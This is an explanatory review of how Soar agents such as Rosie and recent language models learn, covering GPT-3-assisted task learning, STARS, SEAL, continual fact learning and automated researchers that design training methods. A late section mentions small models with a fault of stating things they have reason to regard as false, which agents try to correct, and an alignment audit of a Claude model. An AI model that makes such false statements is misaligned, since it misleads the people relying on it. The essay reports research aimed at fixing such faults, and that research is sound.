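Teaching a robot every detail of a household task is tedious, so members of the group later gave agents based on Rosie a second source of advice. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) connected the agent to GPT-3, a large language model. The agent had to learn to tidy an office kitchen with 30 objects. For each unfamiliar object, it filled in a template with the task, the location and a description of the object, and put a worked example first so that GPT-3 would reply in language the agent could parse. For a plastic bottle on the counter, GPT-3 suggested the goal that the bottle should be in the recycling bin. The agent asked the instructor to confirm the goal, searched for a way to achieve it and learned the result through chunking.

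With instruction alone, the agent needed 757 words from the instructor to complete the whole task. Adding search reduced this to 603 words, and adding both search and GPT-3 reduced it to 360, many of them just "yes" or "no". Without a person to check the suggestions, the agent achieved only 54% of the goals. Among other mistakes, GPT-3 suggested putting dirty mugs in the cupboard and closing a bin that had no lid.

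In a follow-up study, *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) had the agent itself check the language model's suggestions. Their method, STARS, gets many candidate goals from the model. The agent simulates trying to use each one, looking for words it doesn't know, objects it cannot see and actions it cannot perform. If it finds a problem, it describes the problem in a new prompt to the model and requests another answer. A language model then chooses among the goals that pass. The table compares STARS with the earlier template method on three tasks.

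| Task | Goals achieved without human checking: templates | Goals achieved without human checking: STARS | Words from the user with checking: templates | Words from the user with checking: STARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

When a person checked the goals, both methods achieved all of them. The agent's own checks mattered because over 70% of the model's answers in the kitchen task were unusable. Without human checking, much of the remaining shortfall in that task came from missing context. When the researchers told the model to assume, among other things, that dishes on the table were dirty, the score rose to 92.5%. These experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. But even with a better model, the agent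 would still need to learn a particular user's preferences, such as where to keep the cereal.

These agents divide the work between the two levels as the 2018 paper describes, although the paper does not discuss language models. The agent's knowledge determines when to consult the language model and how to check its answers, and chunking records how to act on them. After learning with STARS and human checking, the agent repeated each task perfectly without consulting the language model. The user only had to name the task, which took two words.

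Other work uses language models to translate for Soar agents. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) used them to turn ordinary-language problem descriptions into specifications that an existing reasoning and learning system can use. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) proposed a kitchen assistant in which a language model would interpret the user's speech for a Soar agent. They argued that the limited language of existing agents would not work for people who had not learned its restrictions. They tested parts of the idea in small experiments with ChatGPT, but the Soar project behind the proposal had done little to integrate a language model with its robot agent.

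### Reasoning about one's own performance

Rosie's replay of a lesson is a simple case of metacognition, since the agent is reasoning about its own past behaviour. In their 2025 proposal, Laird and colleagues recommend three additions to the Common Model of Cognition that would support such reasoning more generally:

- **Information about the agent's own processing.** Working memory would include signals about the state of each module, for example that a retrieval has failed or that a remembered item seems familiar.
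- **Episodic memory.** The agent could reconstruct a sequence of its past situations and reason about it.
- **Hypothetical situations.** The agent could apply its normal knowledge to a remembered or imagined situation without confusing it with the present.

Soar's episodic memory and substates already provide much of this, and Rosie's retrospective analysis depends on them. The proposal therefore largely gives the general model features that Soar agents already use.

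The robot that kept opening and closing the refrigerator replays a success to find out what was wasteful, whereas Rosie replays one to find out why it worked. The robot's opportunity to learn came from its instructor's comment that it needed to improve, not from a failure in its own reasoning. Laird and Mohan list this kind of prompt, but Rosie did not use it. Laird and colleagues offer the robot as an illustration and report no experiment with it. They also assume that it already knows to review its past behaviour when someone asks it to improve, so, as with Rosie, the example does not explain how an agent could learn such a strategy for itself.

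## The design argument and models trained offline

Rosie learns from instruction without a learning mechanism made for instruction. Laird and Mohan end their 2018 paper by suggesting that designers could build other kinds of learning in the same way. AI researchers have tended to study learning by analogy, demonstration, instruction and induction in isolation, and to build a special mechanism for each. Laird and Mohan call their alternative "possibly radical". They state it in one paragraph without setting out premises, so the following is a reconstruction:

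1. A general agent has to learn many kinds of things while it is acting.
2. By acting deliberately, it can create the experiences that each kind of learning needs.
3. A core set of automatic mechanisms, shared by all the strategies, can record what matters in those experiences.
4. A general agent may therefore not need a separate mechanism for each kind of learning.

Laird and Mohan claim only that such a design is possible, "not necessarily necessary, but possibly sufficient", so a special-purpose learner that works well doesn't count against their claim. The argument would fail if there were an important kind of learning that no strategy could produce using the shared mechanisms.

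Whether an agent must learn while acting depends on its job. Pat Langley's *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) gives the example of a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest. A spider's web may tangle a rotor, or fog may reduce visibility. The drone then has to notice that its expertise is out of date and adapt quickly enough to finish its mission. It cannot first practise thousands of times in a simulator, because nobody has built one for those conditions. An agent that repeats a few tasks in a stable setting may not need to learn while acting, so the argument applies only to general agents.

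### What Soar still cannot learn

In his 2022 introduction to Soar, Laird rated the architecture on 15 capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents, giving it eight ratings of "yes", five of "partial" and two of "no". He rated learning from experience "partial", although Newell had given it a "yes" in 1990, because designers must build each agent with learning in mind and because agents do not pick up new tasks without the kind of starting knowledge Rosie has. He also wrote that Soar does not automatically learn facts or general perceptual categories, or learn to predict changes in the agent's surroundings or the effects of its actions.

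These gaps matter because a Level 2 strategy can only use mechanisms that exist. A robot might deliberately examine a hundred mugs, but if nothing in its architecture forms perceptual categories, it may not recognise the next one. Sometimes, as Laird and Mohan's argument would lead us to expect, a strategy can make up for a missing mechanism by using knowledge and existing mechanisms. Laird describes a project by Steven Jones in which general-purpose rules use an agent's episodic memories to work out what its actions do. The agent stores the results as facts, and chunking uses them to learn new rules.

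Laird assumes that analogy can also come from knowledge, without special support in the architecture. He cites language as a precedent, since Soar agents process it this way. But he rates Soar's language ability as only "partial", so the precedent gives his assumption limited support.

Laird sees the biggest gap as the ability to "bootstrap", which means starting with the architecture and some innate knowledge and becoming competent at a wide range of tasks. Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts or operators on its own. Laird also warns against treating success on several tasks as proof of a general ability. By that standard, Rosie's success with instruction does not show that shared mechanisms can support every other kind of learning.

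### How much should the architecture specify?

Langley doubts that a general architecture gives a learner enough inductive bias, meaning restrictions on the hypotheses it considers or how it searches through them. Every learner needs some bias, and a stronger one usually lets it learn from fewer examples. Architectures such as Soar require incremental learning and fix the format of what the agent learns, for instance as rules, but they place few restrictions on the content. Langley points out that the Common Model does not even distinguish beliefs from goals.

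He proposes architectures with built-in categories of knowledge about the physical world: concepts, maps, skills and natural processes. When a prediction failed, the agent would consider only revisions to these kinds of knowledge. A drone that kept drifting off course might revise its model of the wind (a process) or of its own steering (a skill), without searching through every rule it could write.

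Laird and Mohan do not discuss this objection, but their theory allows the reply that an agent's existing knowledge can also narrow the search, as Rosie's action models do when Rosie explains why a set of instructions worked. Langley accepts that existing expertise provides a strong bias when only part of the environment changes, though he thinks agents need more. The two sides then disagree about where the extra restrictions should come from. Restrictions built into the architecture help a new agent from the start, but may not suit tasks that have little to do with the physical world. If the restrictions come from knowledge instead, somebody has to supply that knowledge, which brings back the bootstrapping problem.

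Similarly, Laird does not know whether Soar lacks common sense because nobody has encoded enough innate knowledge or because its memories and learning mechanisms are inadequate. Langley reports no experiment that would answer this question.

### Several mechanisms for one skill

There is some experimental evidence on how much extra mechanisms help. Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, compared simulated students on two computer tutoring tasks, fraction arithmetic and the addition of three-digit numbers. Their full system learned each skill with three mechanisms:

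- **How-learning** finds a calculation that reproduces the answer in a worked example, such as adding two digits and keeping the ones digit of the result.
- **Where-learning** finds which boxes on the screen the calculation can apply to.
- **When-learning** uses correct and incorrect attempts to find the conditions for applying it.

A version with two mechanisms kept how-learning and merged the other two mechanisms into one. Versions with one mechanism learned directly which action to take in each situation. The table shows how many problems each learner needed before its average error fell below 10%.

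| Learner | Fractions | Addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mechanism: deep reinforcement learning with worked examples | 11,315 | 9,496 |
| One mechanism: decision tree with worked examples | 1,944 | 7,816 |
| Two mechanisms | 17 | 270 |
| Three mechanisms | 20 | 19 |

Human students needed roughly 9 to 14 problems for fractions, after the researchers shifted the students' learning curve to match the starting error rates. Adding how-learning made by far the biggest difference. Separating "where" from "when" helped a lot with addition, because a skill learned in one column could apply to the others, but it did not help with fractions.

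The learners differed in their starting functions as well as their number of mechanisms. Those with one mechanism had to pick numbers from a long list of possible actions, while the others started with functions such as addition and multiplication. Weitekamp and colleagues respond that in similar experiments, reinforcement learners with equivalent functions still needed thousands of episodes.

This is all consistent with Laird and Mohan, who expect a general agent to have many Level 1 mechanisms, each suited to a different type of data. In an earlier abstract, also called *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Weitekamp (2024) suggested using the separate mechanisms in interactive task learning, where they could draw on a user's instructions. The mechanisms could therefore belong to the kind of shared set that Laird and Mohan want.

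Weitekamp and colleagues object to Laird's view of learning as a side effect of performance. They argue that systems such as Soar have mostly turned existing knowledge into faster procedures, whereas a student makes mistakes at first and gradually acquires new abilities. This is a fair description of chunking, but it is too harsh on Rosie, which learns goals and procedures it did not know before. If the objection is right, the shared set also needs a mechanism that makes risky generalisations from examples and corrects them later.

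### A transformer inside Soar

In 2023 Laird and four colleagues considered adding a very different learning mechanism to Soar. Mohan was not among them, and they did not discuss the two levels. The transformer is the type of neural network behind large language models, and Laird, Wray and colleagues, in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, suggested training one on an agent's own experience. They thought that the usual ways of adapting language models did not amount to lasting learning by an agent at work:

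- Offline training fits a model to a fixed collection of data before anyone uses it, so the model cannot learn a new task or a particular user's preferences later.
- In-context learning adapts the model to material in its current input but leaves its stored parameters, or weights, unchanged. Laird and colleagues find it odd to call this learning, because the effect is temporary.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, but not while the agent is acting, and repeated rounds may destroy earlier knowledge.

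However, Laird and Mohan accepted that adding a memory to the model gives an agent lasting learning, even though the model itself stays the same. Their example was the Generative Agent, which stores its experiences and retrieves them as context for later queries.

In their main design, the transformer becomes another long-term memory in Soar. Working memory changes in waves as perceptions and retrieved items arrive. With each wave, the transformer would learn to predict later changes, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The agent could query the transformer with a deliberate cue, or the transformer could respond automatically to everything in working memory. Its predictions would go into a separate buffer, so the agent could tell them apart from other memories. This would add a new Level 1 mechanism for learning to predict actions and events, one of the gaps Laird had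 listed the year before.

Laird and colleagues foresaw several obstacles. Standard transformers take a sequence as input, but working memory is a network in which many things change at once. Training on one experience at a time might cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. A single agent might also have too little experience to learn from.

Their alternative is to train the transformer while the robot is inactive instead of continuously. A robot that works eight hours a day would rely on Soar's other mechanisms and in-context learning during those hours, then replay its stored episodes afterward to fine-tune the transformer. During longer breaks, it could retrain the transformer from episodic memory. Laird and colleagues compare the daily replay to the way people consolidate memories during sleep.

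Laird and colleagues also suggest that the agent could control the training process itself, which would not fit easily within the definition of Level 1. Choosing which episodes to replay is a Level 2 strategy, but an agent that can also start the training directly controls a learning mechanism, much as Soar agents control the storing of facts. They did not report a test of either design.

### Agents that keep notes

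By the end of 2026, the 2023 criticism applied better to language models than to the agents built around them. Developers still had good reason not to change a released model's weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating them is the loss of certification, because benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file.

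An agent can also learn by writing notes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that design training methods for other models. Each agent starts every round in a fresh session, but it has a file recording what it has tried and how well each attempt worked.

An agent that writes such a file in order to do better later is using a Level 2 strategy. But it stores the file directly, so no automatic mechanism has to consolidate it. This is the same exception as Soar's store command, and here only written records last from one round to the next. If the surrounding software saves each session automatically, the record is closer to Soar's episodic memory, which is Level 1.

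Learning through notes can also make an agent worse at what it learned earlier. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, ACE, the model edits a playbook of advice. The researchers taught each version to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, and tested it on all three throughout. With ACE, the model improved on the financial questions but got worse at them when the biology stage began. Only one method, which changed the weights while keeping the model close to its previous behaviour, finished at or above the original level on all three. The playbook did better when an agent's own actions kept changing its environment, although success still declined over longer chains of tasks. A more capable model might keep better notes, so these results may not apply to the strongest agents.

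Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, reviewed which mechanisms from ten older architectures have counterparts in recent language agents. They found substantial parts of adaptive memory, recovery from failure and skill learning in the recent agents. But no agent in their sample combined Soar's method of detecting a specific impasse, solving it in a separate workspace and compiling the solution into a chunk for next time. An agent that uses notes has to find and interpret the right one, whereas a chunk applies as soon as its conditions match. Fan and Lan propose testing whether adding Soar's combination would improve performance, but they do not claim that it would.

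### Models that write their own training data

A model can also write the training data used to update its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes several of its implications. A program fine-tunes the model on these implications and then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning favours the implications that led to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

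Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passages, and training on the passages alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications the model wrote itself raised the score to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after it. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

SEAL covers something that the experiments with Rosie did not. The fine-tuning procedure corresponds to Level 1, and writing the training material resembles Level 2. The model also learned how to write that material through an automatic mechanism, and Laird and Mohan believe agents acquire their strategies this way. The match is incomplete because the model did not adopt learning as a goal. The researchers decided what it would study, when, and how to measure success.

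In another experiment, a smaller model learned to solve abstract puzzles and chose some settings for its own training, including the learning rate. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% when it only saw examples in its input. The test had eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. By choosing a learning rate, the model acted on its own learning mechanism, which comes close to Level 3 and is something Soar agents cannot do.

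*Toward Autonomy* (Conway-Smith and West, 2024) argued that a language model can recommend learning strategies but cannot learn which ones work best or make them automatic through practice. The thesis *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) made a narrower claim, that models cannot refine such strategies over time without human involvement. SEAL is a partial counterexample to the 2024 claim because the model learned through practice which material worked. But people designed that practice, so SEAL does not refute the claim in the thesis.

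### Learning one fact after another

SEAL's performance on earlier passages declined as the model learned new ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied this problem by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained the model either on the same statement in two formats or on 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the other nineteen, while the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%.

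This supports the idea behind Level 2, that better experiences can greatly improve what a fixed mechanism learns. But in a further experiment, the way the model had learned a fact made no clear difference to whether it could still use that fact after learning ten more. Using varied examples to teach the later facts raised retention by about 38 percentage points. A strategy for preserving one memory would therefore have to cover everything the agent learned afterwards. Soar avoids this problem when it learns by chunking, because each new rule is a separate item and does not overwrite the others.

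Some of the forgetting was a failure to use knowledge the model still partly retained. Even when it could no longer answer any question about a fact, it usually gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before training. O'Neill and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to write the examples, so they did not test whether a model could write good examples for itself. Their results come from small models but suggest that the 2023 worry about repeated fine-tuning was still justified.

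### AI agents that change how other models learn

Chen and colleagues built agents that work directly on training methods, so the agents might seem to reach Level 3, which consists of deliberate attempts to change Level 1 mechanisms. Each agent tries to correct one fault in a small open model, such as a tendency to state things the model has reason to regard as false. The agent consults earlier research, proposes a method, writes the program and trains the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scores the result, and the agent tries again.

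Experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

These agents can change another model's training objective as well as its data, so they do alter learning mechanisms, but not their own. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, learns the same way after improving Qwen3.5-2B as it did before. In Laird and Mohan's scheme, the agents are closer to Level 0, which includes the designers of an artificial agent.

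In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could create training data but could not propose new training methods, so its role was closer to a teacher's (Level 2+) than a designer's. With its best solution, which used about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So good experiences can achieve a lot even when the training method is fixed. But in the work on small models, Chen and colleagues found that the choice of objective mattered more than the choice of data. If that holds more widely, an agent that can only arrange its own experiences may miss some of the largest improvements.

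To reach Level 3, an agent would have to apply such methods to its own learning mechanism. A model that trained its successor would be a borderline case, because whether it reached Level 3 would depend on whether the two count as one agent. Laird and Mohan had in mind a single, long-lived agent, and it is not obvious how to apply that idea to models that developers copy, retrain and replace.
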